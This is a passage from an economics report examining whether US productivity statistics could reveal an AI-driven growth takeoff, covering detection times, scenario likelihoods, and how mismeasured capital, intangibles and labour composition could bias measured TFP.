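| Growth rises from 4% to 10% a year | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
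| Growth rises from 4% to 50% a year | 4.5% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| AI researchers start at 1% of the human number and double yearly | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

(The growth rates of research input are continuous annual rates.)

The last row assumes that artificial researchers are perfect substitutes for human ones, which maximises the effect on TFP. Even so, they add only 8 per cent to research input after three years and 32 per cent after five. Without a lag, TFP growth reaches 2.8 per cent after seven years and 9.4 per cent after ten. An observer who saw only the first five years could easily mistake this path for ordinary growth.

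If every idea took exactly five years to come into use, none of the four changes would affect TFP until the sixth year. Few ideas take that long, and software improvements can reach millions of users within weeks. But a new drug needs trials and a new industrial process needs a factory, so an average of five years isn't implausible for research as a whole.

These paths start from 1.3 per cent because Bloom and colleagues add the contribution of R&D back into TFP, whereas the official series has averaged 0.9 per cent a year since 1987. It is therefore better to compare the data with the predicted rise in growth than with the predicted growth rate.

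### How many years of data would be enough?

Between 2021 and 2025, annual TFP growth had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which mostly reflects the pandemic and the recovery from it. Utilisation-adjusted TFP growth over the last four quarters had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If quarterly errors are independent, averaging four quarters halves this to about 1.1 points for an annual figure. Both estimates use very few observations, but an annual standard deviation of one point seems reasonable for a calm period, and 1.8 points for a turbulent one.

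The average of n years of data has a standard error equal to the annual noise divided by the square root of n. By the usual statistical convention, a measured gain has to be about two standard errors from zero to count as real. For an 80 per cent chance that the measurement passes this test, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors. This gives

years needed = (2.8 × annual noise / gain in growth)²

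| Permanent gain in TFP growth | Noise of 1 point | Noise of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 125 years | 400 years |
| 1 point | 8 years | 25 years |
| 3 points | 1 year | 3 years |

The calculation treats the old growth rate as known exactly. If economists have to estimate it from 32 years of earlier data, detecting a one-point gain takes about ten years instead of eight, and no amount of later data is enough to detect a quarter-point gain. If they use only the 12 years from 2007 to 2019, detecting a one-point gain takes more than 20 years.

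Revisions of 0.2 points can obscure a quarter-point gain, though they hardly affect the search for a one-point gain. The problem is worse because the Bureau has often revised consecutive years in the same direction, and such errors don't average out.

Gains that build up gradually take longer to detect than their eventual size suggests. With one point of noise and no lag, the rise in research growth from 4 to 10 per cent a year would take about 16 years to detect. A sudden doubling of research input would take eight years, because its effect is largest at the start. Research growth of 50 per cent a year would take about three years. The artificial workforce that doubles every year would be detectable only in the ninth year, when TFP growth was passing 5 per cent a year.

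These detection times assume a standard test that uses only TFP. Forecasters need less certainty to change their forecasts, and combining TFP with other data would speed up detection. The 1990s provide a rough check on the formula. With one percentage point of noise, it takes three and a half years to detect a gain of 1.5 points, which is about how much faster adjusted TFP grew in 1996–2004 than in the years that followed. That timing falls within the period when the Congressional Budget Office was raising its projection.

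### Which scenarios the record makes unlikely

Recorded TFP growth was 1.6, 1.5 and 0.8 per cent in 2023, 2024 and 2025. One can test each scenario against these figures by calculating how much more probable they are without the change than with it. This calculation assumes that the change began at the start of 2023, that ideas came into use immediately, and that growth would otherwise have continued at the long-run official average of 0.9 per cent. It also assumes that annual noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

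| Change beginning in 2023 | Predicted TFP growth, 2023 / 2024 / 2025 (%) | How many times more probable the data are without it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent gain of 3 points | 3.9 / 3.9 / 3.9 | 20,000 |
| Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry path | 3.4 / 3.4 / 3.4 | 600 |
| Research growth of 50% a year | 1.2 / 2.1 / 3.4 | 24 |
| Research input doubles once | 2.2 / 2.1 / 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Permanent gain of 1 point | 1.9 / 1.9 / 1.9 | 1.3 |
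| Research growth of 10% a year | 0.9 / 1.0 / 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Permanent gain of 0.25 points | 1.2 / 1.2 / 1.2 | 0.8 |

The largest figures depend heavily on the assumed noise. With 1.8 points of noise, the figure of 20,000 falls to about 20, and the figure of 24 for research growth of 50 per cent a year falls to about 3. The low productivity figure for 2025 also accounts for much of these results, and the November revisions will probably raise it slightly. A permanent gain of 3 points is still very unlikely under either noise assumption. The computer-industry path is also very unlikely if annual noise was near one point.

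The evidence against a rapid surge in economy-wide research is more fragile. If new ideas took five years on average to come into use, research growth of 50 per cent a year would have added less than half a point to TFP growth by 2025, and the 24 in the table would fall to about 1. Three years of TFP data are evidence against a research surge only if its results spread quickly.

For smaller changes, the numbers are so close to one that the record is almost useless. It can't distinguish unchanged TFP growth from a one-percentage-point gain, which would still be large. Sustained for 20 years, that gain would raise output by about 22 per cent, and by more once capital had responded. The TFP figures for 2023–25 therefore don't prove that AI has done nothing for productivity.

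Output growth can also be used to test the more dramatic scenarios. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, fits a simple statistical model to quarterly GDP growth since late 2020. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 per cent would lie well outside the range that should contain 99 per cent of quarters under the model, while a quarter at 5 per cent would not. GDP grew only 2.1 per cent over the four quarters to mid-2026, so the jump to about 10 per cent that would follow Davidson and colleagues' simulated shock had not happened by then.

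FAI applies the same model to forecasts by people in the AI industry. Elon Musk has predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, a period that extends into 2027 if counted from FAI's January 2026 article. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon expects growth above 5 per cent in 2027. FAI notes that one quarter at that rate would prove little. A full year would be better evidence because random quarterly movements partly cancel out. A 2001 forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil has already failed. He argued that accelerating technology would soon let the US economy grow more than 3.5 per cent a year, but between 2002 and 2024 it did so only in 2004 and in 2021, when it was rebounding from the pandemic.

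The record leaves open several other possibilities, including a capital-led takeoff and a feedback loop inside AI companies that have not yet sold its results. Output had not accelerated by mid-2026, so a capital-led takeoff could only happen later. TFP data are almost useless for testing either possibility.

The record also can't exclude a threshold that the economy has not yet crossed. In Davidson and colleagues' model, that threshold is AI doing 13 per cent of the work in every sector. On the model's assumptions, AI did no more than about 1 per cent of the work in final production in 2025. The model predicts slow growth at that share, so observing slow growth can't show whether the threshold is real or how soon AI will reach it.

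Research input would give an earlier warning than TFP. In the scenario where artificial researchers start at 1 per cent of the human number and double every year, they would equal nearly a third of the human research workforce after five years, but TFP growth would have risen by only 0.4 points. Governments already survey firms about their R&D staff and spending. If they also asked how much research AI systems did, they could detect the change several years before it appeared in the productivity statistics.

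## How mismeasured capital could overturn the tests

The official figures make a sudden jump in TFP growth since 2023 very unlikely, but only if statisticians have measured capital about right. When they miss some growth in capital, they subtract too little from output growth, which makes measured TFP growth too high. But capital goods also count as output in the year a country makes them, so the same mistake can lower measured output growth. Which effect is larger depends on where the goods come from and how long the mistake has lasted.

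### Chip prices and imported chips

Statisticians turn spending on computers into a quantity by dividing it by a price index. Suppose a server costs the same as last year's but does 20 per cent more work. If the index doesn't adjust for the improvement, the accounts understate growth in real server investment by 20 percentage points.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, derive what this does to TFP. Let q be the growth in investment that the index misses each year, i the share of output that firms spend on these goods, and k the share of all income that the goods earn as capital. True output growth exceeds measured growth by i × q. Once the error has lasted long enough to affect the whole stock, capital also grows q points faster than measured, which adds k × q to the growth of inputs. So

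true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (i − k) × q

In US data, investment is smaller than capital income, so in the long run the error makes measured TFP growth too high. At first it makes measured TFP growth too low, because output includes new machines immediately while the capital stock changes slowly.

GDP includes imported machines as investment but, unlike domestic ones, also subtracts them as imports, so an error that affects both entries equally cancels out. That leaves only the error in capital input, which makes measured TFP growth too high by k × q. The table assumes that servers account for 0.8 per cent of output, earn 1 per cent of income and improve 20 percentage points a year faster than the index shows.

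| Servers | Missed output growth (points) | Missed contribution of capital (points) | True minus measured TFP growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-made, first year | 0.16 | 0 | +0.16 |
| US-made, after many years | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| Imported, first year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imported, after many years | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The United States has moved from the upper half of this table towards the lower half. Domestic production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9 per cent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 per cent by 2014. Over the same period, the official price indexes became less accurate. They show computer prices falling 19.3 per cent a year in 1995–2004 and 6.6 per cent in 2004–14, while the alternative indexes that Byrne and colleagues use show falls of 27.3 and 18.6 per cent. Correcting the prices of computers, communications equipment and semiconductors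 raises TFP growth by 0.09 percentage points a year in the earlier period and lowers it by 0.04 in the later one.

The import prices look especially unreliable. From 1995 the official price index for imported computers fell 14 points a year more slowly than the index for American ones. If both indexes were right, imported computers were becoming relatively more expensive and should have lost customers, but their share of the market rose from 50 to 90 per cent. More than 60 per cent of the value in the import index came from prices that multinational companies charge their own subsidiaries, which may not follow the market.

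During the AI boom, the official US price index for business investment in computers and related equipment rose 5 per cent between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026). In the reconstruction of Davidson and colleagues' shock, chips are assumed to deliver 27.5 per cent more computing per dollar each year. If that were true of everything in BEA's category, the index would miss about 32 points of improvement a year. If the equipment also had a 1 per cent share of income and were all imported, measured TFP growth would be 0.3 points too high, and correcting it would lower the 2025 figure from 0.8 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

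That is probably an overestimate. The category includes laptops, printers and storage as well as AI chips, and a shortage can raise the price of a chip whose quality hasn't changed. Computing per dollar is also an imperfect measure of what a chip is worth to its owner. But relying on technical specifications can understate price declines. When researchers measured microprocessors by their speed on real tasks instead of by features such as clock speed, they found that prices fell over 20 percentage points a year faster from 2000 to 2013.

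Correcting official statistics for the progress they miss in imported chips raises measured capital growth and lowers TFP growth further. Defenders of takeoff models often argue that the statistics miss progress in computing, but this correction weakens the case that better technology is already accelerating growth and strengthens the case that growth is coming from capital accumulation.

Subtracting imports also causes confusion about GDP. ColoradoBiz describes a dispute over data centres in which some economists calculate that much of the spending reduces growth. If a company buys $100 billion of foreign servers, investment and imports both rise by $100 billion, so GDP doesn't change. Constructing the building that houses the servers raises output immediately, while the servers raise it only once they are running.

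### Software and AI services

Most software that American firms use is American, so errors in software prices affect both measured output and measured capital. BEA adjusts the price index for packaged software for quality, but it can't observe prices for custom software or for programs that firms write themselves. It values these partly by the cost of programmers and other inputs. Byrne and colleagues test an extreme case in which true software prices fell 5 per cent a year faster than measured after 2004. Labour productivity growth rises by about 0.1 percentage points, but TFP growth hardly changes, because the extra output and the extra capital nearly cancel out.

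Sales to households and foreigners, by contrast, add to output without adding to American capital. A May 2026 Federal Reserve note lists three problems with official consumer software prices. The price index covers goods such as flash drives that aren't in the spending category, changes in how companies charge make prices harder to compare over time, and the prices aren't explicitly adjusted for quality.

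Suppose households and foreign customers buy US-made AI services worth 0.3 per cent of output, and the price indexes miss 50 points of improvement a year. Measured TFP growth is then 0.15 points too low. If these sales tripled as a share of output each year, the error would be 0.45 points after one year and 1.35 after two. A growing error like this could hide an acceleration, but not for long, because these sales would reach 2.7 per cent of output after two years, and revenue can be measured without a price index.

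### The productivity J-curve

Firms also make investments that never enter the accounts as capital. If a company with a hundred employees takes ten of them off customer orders to redesign its work around AI, recorded output falls while hours stay the same, so TFP falls. But those ten employees are producing a better-organised company. When they go back to customer orders, the new organisation lets everyone produce more, and TFP rises although the accounts show no new capital.

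Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. To derive a simple version, let v be unrecorded investment and w the income that the unrecorded capital earns, both as percentages of recorded output. True output is higher than recorded output by v per cent. The inputs are also larger than recorded, by an amount worth w per cent. If v and w are small, relative prices are constant and ordinary capital grows in step with output, then

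understatement of the TFP level = v − w

understatement of TFP growth = annual change in (v − w)

At first, firms invest heavily but have accumulated little capital, so v rises faster than w. Later, investment levels off while the capital keeps growing, so w catches up. The example below assumes true TFP growth of 1 per cent every year. Unrecorded investment rises by 1 per cent of output a year for four years and then stops rising. The unrecorded capital loses 20 per cent of its value a year and must earn a return of 10 per cent, while output grows 3 per cent a year.

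| Year | v (%) | w (%) | v − w (%) | Measured TFP growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 |

Someone who saw only the first five years would conclude that TFP growth had risen from zero to almost 2 per cent, although true growth never changed. The J-curve can therefore create a false takeoff as well as hide a real one. In the long run w settles at 5.2 per cent, above v, for the same reason that long-lasting errors in the prices of US-made capital goods make measured TFP growth too high.

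Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their own, more elaborate version to US data in 2021. After allowing for the unrecorded assets that accompany computers and software, they found that TFP was 11.3 per cent higher than the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017. The widening gap adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth over that period. This correction is substantial, but it also raises growth before 2004, so it explains only part of the slowdown.

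They infer the size of the unrecorded assets from the stock market. If investors value a company at several dollars more for each dollar of software it owns, the extra value suggests that it also invested in training, data and reorganisation. The extra value could also reflect market power or investors' excessive optimism, in which case the correction is too large. Using AI companies' share prices to make the same estimate today would be risky.

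Measuring the spending directly gives a correction in the opposite direction. When Byrne and colleagues include what they estimate firms spent on training, branding, design, organisation and new financial products, their estimate of TFP growth is lower by 0.17 points a year in 1995–2004 and 0.05 in 2004–14 than when they correct only equipment and software prices. By then the stocks of these assets were large enough for the extra capital to outweigh the extra output. Because the two methods give corrections in opposite directions after 2004, the J-curve isn't a reliable basis for adding a few tenths of a point to recent growth.

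Economists differ on which part of the curve AI has reached. The Decoder reports that Brynjolfsson thinks the United States is leaving the investment phase for a "harvest phase", and that he puts productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggests that the economy may still be on the descending part. In a harvest phase, true TFP growth is slower than the official figures show, whereas on the descending part it is faster.

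The harvest is hard to see in the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts labour productivity growth in 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and TFP growth slowed that year, whereas a harvest should have raised it. The fall in utilisation-adjusted TFP over the year to mid-2026 fits Imas's suggestion better, though it may be only noise. The Decoder points out that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm, which gives him a commercial interest in the question.

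One can calculate how much unrecorded investment a hidden takeoff would need without knowing which phase the economy is in. Recorded TFP growth averaged 1.3 per cent in 2023–25. It would have averaged 3.4 per cent on Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry path. Hiding the difference for three years would require v − w to rise by 6.3 per cent of output, or about $2 trillion a year in a $31 trillion economy. That is ten times Epoch AI's estimate of what the major AI firms spent in 2024. Firms that adopt AI also make some unrecorded investment, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so $2 trillion isn't believable.

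A takeoff also gets harder to hide as it proceeds. If the true TFP growth rate rose by half a percentage point every year while the measured rate stayed flat, v − w would have to rise by 7.5 per cent of output over five years and by 27.5 per cent over ten. Unrecorded investment could hide the first few years of a gradual acceleration, but after a decade more than a quarter of the economy would have to be producing things that the accounts don't record as output.

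### How the accounts treat AI models

The national accounts already include some AI investment. According to New Space Economy (2026), BEA has no separate category for AI and records it through software, research and development, semiconductors, data services and purchases between firms. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) works through examples of how GDP counts the production and use of AI software.

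Two firms that use the same AI model can affect GDP differently. If a bank pays a monthly fee for an AI service, the fee is a business expense. GDP includes the AI company's sale but subtracts the bank's purchase, so output rises only if the bank produces more. If the bank instead builds a system that it will use for several years, the cost of building it counts as investment and raises GDP at once. A shift from buying AI to building it can therefore raise recorded output and capital without any change in technology.

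The new international standard for national accounts, the 2025 System of National Accounts, lists AI as a distinct type of software and treats data as an asset. The recommended way to value data is to add up the costs of producing it, including labour, purchased inputs and wear on equipment, with a mark-up for commercial producers. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that valuing data is circular, because training data becomes more valuable when the models trained on it improve. Adding up production costs does not capture that increase in value.

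Cost-based values are also a problem for the AI models themselves. Suppose companies spend 0.3 per cent of output on training models, and better algorithms let the same budget produce three times as much effective training each year. If statisticians deflate this spending by the cost of chips, electricity and engineers, measured real investment doesn't grow. True output growth is about 0.33 points higher than measured, since tripling is a continuous growth rate of 110 per cent. Measured TFP growth is too low by that amount at first. If capital income from the models is 0.4 per cent of national income, measured TFP growth is eventually too high by about 0.11 points.

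Statisticians could also underestimate the spending itself. Scaling up from programmers' pay would work for ordinary software, but researchers' pay may be only a third of the cost of developing an AI model. If statisticians used the scaling factor for ordinary software, measured investment would leave out much of the spending on computing.

Statisticians have begun to test alternatives. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026) adds the data that firms produce for their own use to the US accounts for 2002 to 2024, which changes both output and capital input. Under the J-curve formula, this need not raise TFP growth. If investment in data and the income it earns are both constant shares of output, adding them raises measured output but not its growth rate. BEA's director, Arora (2026), announced experimental statistics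 on the size of the American AI economy for 2026, which are due to cover data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. A regular series of this kind would give the J-curve's v a firmer basis than share prices do.

Household consumption doesn't directly include what people gain from free AI services. Coyle and Poquiz cite 2025 figures of 15.5 million paying subscribers and about 400 million weekly users for OpenAI, so roughly 96 per cent of users paid nothing. For earlier free services such as search and social media, Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers' gains were equivalent to an extra 0.3 percentage points of business output growth a year. They argue that these gains don't belong in business productivity, because people produce them with their own leisure time. The same reasoning applies to someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. But if someone uses a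 free chatbot at work, the employer's output should include the benefit.

### Lifetimes, idle data centres and market power

An asset's rental cost, which sets its weight in capital input, is the return its owner requires plus the value it loses in a year. For AI chips, that loss is large and uncertain. A chip that loses value evenly loses 17 per cent of its price each year if it lasts six years, and 33 per cent if it lasts three. With a required return of 10 per cent, the annual rental cost per dollar of chips is 27 cents for the six-year life and 43 cents for the three-year life.

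Suppose spending on these chips equals 1 per cent of output and has been growing 50 per cent a year. With six-year lives, the chips in use are worth 1.5 per cent of a year's output and earn 0.40 per cent of income. With three-year lives, fewer old chips remain in use, but their rental cost is enough higher that they earn 0.52 per cent. If statisticians assume six years when the true life is three, they therefore give a fast-growing asset too little weight and overstate TFP growth by about 0.06 percentage points. Once spending levels off, they would understate TFP growth instead. The recorded stock would eventually quadruple from its level at that point, while the true stock would grow only 2.5-fold, so they would subtract too much capital growth.

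A data centre can also count as capital before it is in use. Statisticians record construction as it happens, and servers may wait for a power connection after delivery. Suppose $300 billion of buildings and equipment stood idle, with a rental cost of 30 per cent a year. The accounts would include $90 billion of capital services, about 0.3 per cent of GDP, that produced nothing. If that backlog built up within a year, measured TFP growth would be 0.3 percentage points too low. While the backlog stayed the same size, there would be no further error, and when the machines started up, measured growth would be 0.3 points too high. The utilisation adjustment relies on hours per worker, so it would probably not correct for this.

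Market power affects the weights on all capital and labour. If a firm charges 10 per cent more than its marginal cost, it pays each worker less than the last worker hired adds to output, and labour's true effect on output is 1.1 times its share of income. With the 2025 labour share of 0.62, the true weights would be 0.68 on labour and 0.32 on capital. Official statistics count the profit as capital income, so they give capital a weight of 0.38.

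This would make measured TFP growth 0.1 percentage points too low for 2025, and almost 1.2 points too low if capital grew 20 per cent a year. Because the error rises with capital growth, it could hide an acceleration, but capital input grew only 2.7 per cent in 2025, so it can't have hidden much by then.

### Explosive growth with flat TFP

In one case flat TFP growth would be consistent with explosive growth even if every statistic were perfect. Suppose AI systems and robots can do all work, and statisticians count them fully as capital. Output then depends on capital alone:

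Y = aK

Here a is the annual output from one unit of capital. If the economy invests a share i of its output and capital wears out at rate d, then

growth of K = i × a − d

Since a is constant, output grows at the same rate as capital. Capital earns all the income, so its weight is one, and

TFP growth = growth of Y − 1 × growth of K = 0

Suppose a is 1, so a dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year. If 30 per cent of output is invested and 10 per cent of capital wears out each year, output grows 20 per cent a year indefinitely, even if technology never improves. Accumulation can't do this in an ordinary economy, because each worker has more and more machines and each extra machine adds less. With a weight of 0.38 on capital, 10 per cent more capital raises output by only 3.8 per cent. If machines do all the work, it raises output by 10 per cent, so investment grows as fast as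 the capital stock and growth doesn't slow.

Growth of 20 per cent a year would transform the world, but it isn't explosive in the strict sense, because the rate stays constant. It can rise for a while if people invest more. With half of output invested it would be 40 per cent, and it could never exceed 90 per cent. Explosive growth requires machines that keep getting cheaper for the work they do. Suppose the machines come from abroad and a given amount of output buys 20 per cent more machine capacity each year. A perfect price index counts the improvement as more capital, and the growth rate becomes

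growth of K = 0.3 × 1.2^t − 0.1

where t is the number of years.

| Year | Growth of output and capital | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 26% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 42% | 0% |
| 5 | 65% | 0% |

This is the Type I explosion that Aghion and colleagues describe. If the country made the machines itself, its statisticians would also count the machines' improvement as output. Annual output growth and TFP growth would both be about 6 percentage points higher (0.3 × 20), but TFP growth would still be constant while output growth accelerated. The machines can improve through ordinary research at its usual pace.

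Automated research raises technology A directly, so its effect appears in TFP growth. In the one-sector model, with λ − β at one half and TFP growth of 4 per cent when the feedback starts, TFP growth reaches 5 per cent after ten years, 6.7 after twenty and 10 after thirty. Capital also grows faster, but only because better technology makes more capital worth having. Since the explosion comes at year 50 in this model, a century of constant TFP growth would rule out this path at these parameter values, but it would not be evidence about capital accumulation.

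The two mechanisms also imply different paths for investment. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a climate-economy model called DICE-AI to calculate how much of its output the world should invest in AI. If AI only speeds up research, the best investment rate falls over time because ideas get harder to find. If AI only automates tasks and deepens capital, the rate generally rises because the benefits of automation build up gradually. With both effects, the rate falls and then rises. This is a weaker test than measuring capital's share of income because companies don't follow an ideal plan, but a long rise in AI investment alongside flat TFP growth would suggest accumulation.

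Flat TFP growth in the limiting case also depends on income shares keeping up with changes in technology. If capital had replaced all labour in production but statisticians still gave it a weight of 0.38, measured TFP would grow by 12.4 per cent when output grew by 20 per cent.

The growth of capital is the most direct evidence about whether accumulation of this kind has begun. Suppose the official index missed all 32 points of improvement in computing equipment in 2025 and the equipment earned 1 per cent of income. Correcting for this would raise the growth of US capital input from 2.7 to about 3.5 per cent, still far below the 20 per cent at which the example starts.

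## How mismeasured labour could overturn the tests

Labour earns a larger share of US income than capital does, so an error in measured labour growth distorts TFP more than an equal error in capital growth. Statisticians can count hours of work, at least roughly, but they have to infer skill from pay.

### Building the labour composition index

An hour from a newly hired employee usually produces less than an hour from an experienced one, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental Labor Composition for Detailed Industries* (2023) points out. The labour composition index allows for such differences by grouping workers. The bureau's *New Method for Estimating Labor Composition for Total Factor Productivity Measurement* lists eight age groups (age is a stand-in for experience), six levels of education and a division between employees and the self-employed. With two sexes, that makes up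 to 192 groups in each industry.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics weights each group by its share of all wages, averaged over two years. It then calculates

growth of labour composition = weighted sum of the groups' growth in hours − growth of total hours

Suppose graduates and non-graduates each work half of all hours, and graduates earn $45 an hour while non-graduates earn $25. Graduates then receive 64 per cent of wages. If their hours grow 2 per cent and non-graduates' hours don't change, total hours grow 1 per cent, while hours weighted by each group's share of wages grow 1.3 per cent. The difference, 0.3 per cent, is the growth in labour composition.

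The growth identity in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Handbook of Methods* weights composition growth by labour's share of cost. With a share of 0.65, overstating composition growth by 0.5 percentage points a year lowers measured TFP growth by about 0.33 points, and understating it by the same amount raises measured TFP growth equally. An error of this size equals two fifths of the TFP growth recorded for 2025.

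An error of half a percentage point a year would be extreme, because labour composition in private business grew only 0.5 per cent a year between 1987 and 2020. An error that large would mean that education and experience add nothing to output, even though employers pay extra for them.

Estimates for single industries are less reliable. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its method in 2022, its estimate of growth in labour composition over 2005–20 rose only from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent a year for private business, but from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent for data processing and internet publishing. Adjusting for composition can also make a large difference in a single year. In semiconductor manufacturing, it lowers TFP growth over 2005–21 only from 2.0 to 1.9 per cent a year, but it turns a 1.4 per cent fall in labour input in 2021 into a 0.9 per cent rise.

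### When pay is a poor guide to skill

The index is accurate only if differences in pay match differences in what workers add to output. Discrimination, seniority rules and bargaining power can all prevent that. The resulting errors affect measured TFP growth only when the mix of workers changes, since the index doesn't change if every group's hours grow at the same rate.

Education is the most important case, because the share of US workers with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 30 to 41 per cent between 2005 and 2021. If graduates earn 70 per cent more than other workers, this shift alone raises measured labour composition by about 0.4 per cent a year. But some graduates would have earned more than average without a degree. If a third of the pay gap reflects ability they already had, the index overstates composition growth by 0.13 points a year, and measured TFP growth is 0.08 points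 too low.

A similar problem arises when workers change industries. Shu finds in *Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services* that people who moved from manufacturing into professional services earned more than the workers already there, while those who moved into education, health and public services earned less. In Li's comparison, professional services was the only industry with high AI adoption whose contribution to productivity growth clearly rose after the pandemic. An inflow of more able workers could explain part of that rise, but Shu's data cover earlier moves between industries, and he finds that selection has little effect on the service sector as a whole.

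### Young workers, immigrants and missing hours

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the index has a cyclical component. When low-paid workers lose their jobs first in a recession, the average skill of the remaining workforce rises. Stewart (2022) uses such an index, along with TFP and capital, to explain why output per hour grew so strongly in the middle of the pandemic.

By 2025 labour composition growth was close to normal again, at 0.6 per cent. Recent changes in the age and education of the workforce have therefore affected the index about as much as usual, unless large changes cancelled each other out.

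Weak hiring of young workers can raise labour productivity. Suppose workers under 25 supply 10 per cent of hours and receive 6 per cent of wages. Suppose also that their hours fall by a tenth and AI lets firms keep output unchanged at negligible cost. Total hours fall 1 per cent, so output per hour rises 1 per cent. Changes in workforce composition account for 0.26 percentage points of that rise, higher capital per hour for 0.35 and TFP for only 0.39. A firm that reports the full 1 per cent as the benefit of AI would overstate the technical gain by a factor of two and a half.

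Immigration can cause an error because the Bureau's groups don't distinguish workers by birthplace. An immigrant and a native of the same age, sex and education count equally even if their pay differs. Statisticians may also miss some workers, or count hours that people were paid for but didn't work. The table uses assumed rather than estimated inputs to show how large such errors could be in a single year.

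| Assumed change | Error in growth of labour input (points) | Error in TFP growth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants' share of hours falls by one point, and they earn 20% less than others in their group | 0.2 too low | 0.13 too high |
| One million uncounted workers on half the average wage leave the country | 0.3 too high | 0.2 too low |
| AI saves staff 1% of their time, which they take as unrecorded breaks | 1.0 too high | 0.65 too low |

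A one-point fall in immigrants' share within a year would be a sharp break with the past. The foreign-born share of US workers rose from 5.6 per cent in 1970 to 17.9 per cent in 2021, or about a quarter of a point a year, according to Ekerdt and Wu's July 2026 appendix on the research workforce. The two immigration errors also push measured TFP growth in opposite directions, so we can't tell whether falling immigration makes it too high or too low without knowing how many of the departing workers statisticians had counted.

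Unrecorded breaks are the most interesting possibility for AI, because workers who save time have a reason not to report it. Such breaks could hide a year or two of modest gains, but not a takeoff. To account for the gap of about 2 points between recorded TFP growth and Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry path, official statistics would have to overstate labour input growth by more than 3 points every year. Recorded labour input grew 1.1 per cent in 2025, so actual work would have had to shrink by about 2 per cent a year.

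### When AI closes the gap between novices and experts

Suppose a call centre uses 50 hours of work from experts, who produce $40 an hour, and 50 from novices, who produce $20. Pay matches output, and labour is the only input. A cheap AI assistant then makes novices as productive as experts. Output rises from $3,000 to $4,000. Neither group's hours change, so recorded labour input stays the same and TFP rises by a third.

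The wage gap affects measured TFP once the firm changes its mix of staff. If the firm replaces ten expert hours with ten novice hours, output doesn't change. But if novices still earn half as much as experts, statisticians record a fall of about 7 per cent in labour input, so TFP appears to rise another 7 per cent even though technology hasn't changed again. If novices' pay has caught up by then, measured labour input and TFP both stay the same.

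Slow-moving wages cause the opposite error when the workforce becomes more experienced. If AI halves the true value of experience and education, labour composition should grow perhaps 0.25 per cent a year instead of 0.5. Statisticians who still use the old pay gaps would credit workers with too much extra skill, and measured TFP growth would be 0.16 percentage points too low.

In either case, the gain from helping novices ends once they have caught up. If the novices affected receive 10 per cent of all wages and AI makes them 15 per cent more productive, national TFP rises by about 1 per cent in total. Spread over five years, that adds 0.2 points a year to TFP growth, which then returns to its old rate. Such a rise would show that AI is useful in ordinary work, but it would not be evidence for or against explosive growth from automated research.

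### The declining average ability of researchers

Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 for β assumes that the average researcher is as able as in the past. If research expanded by recruiting less able people, output per researcher would have fallen even if ideas had not become harder to find.

*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) defines researchers as scientists and engineers whose main activity is research or development. Their share of the US labour force grew from 0.6 per cent in 1960 to 1.4 per cent in 2017, and their number rose sixfold. The expansion came from more people going to college, as the share of graduates who became researchers fell from 5.6 to about 3.7 per cent.

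To measure what this did to ability, Ekerdt and Wu look at people who changed jobs. Researchers who left for other work had earned about 8 per cent less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. Researchers' earnings have also become more unequal since 1960, as we would expect if colleges now admit people with a wider range of ability. Ekerdt and Wu fit a model of college and career choices to these patterns and conclude that researchers' average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. The July 2026 appendix puts the fall at 52.6 per cent by 2021, or about 1.2 per cent a year.

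Most of this estimate depends on assuming that ability explains the whole rise in earnings inequality among graduates. Inequality can also rise because technology or market power rewards a few people more. Attributing a fifth of the rise to other causes would shrink the estimated decline by roughly 30 per cent, according to Ekerdt and Wu's own sensitivity figures.

Patent data provide some independent support. Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that less experience could explain some of the difference. Overall, the evidence for a decline seems good, but the evidence for its size is much weaker.

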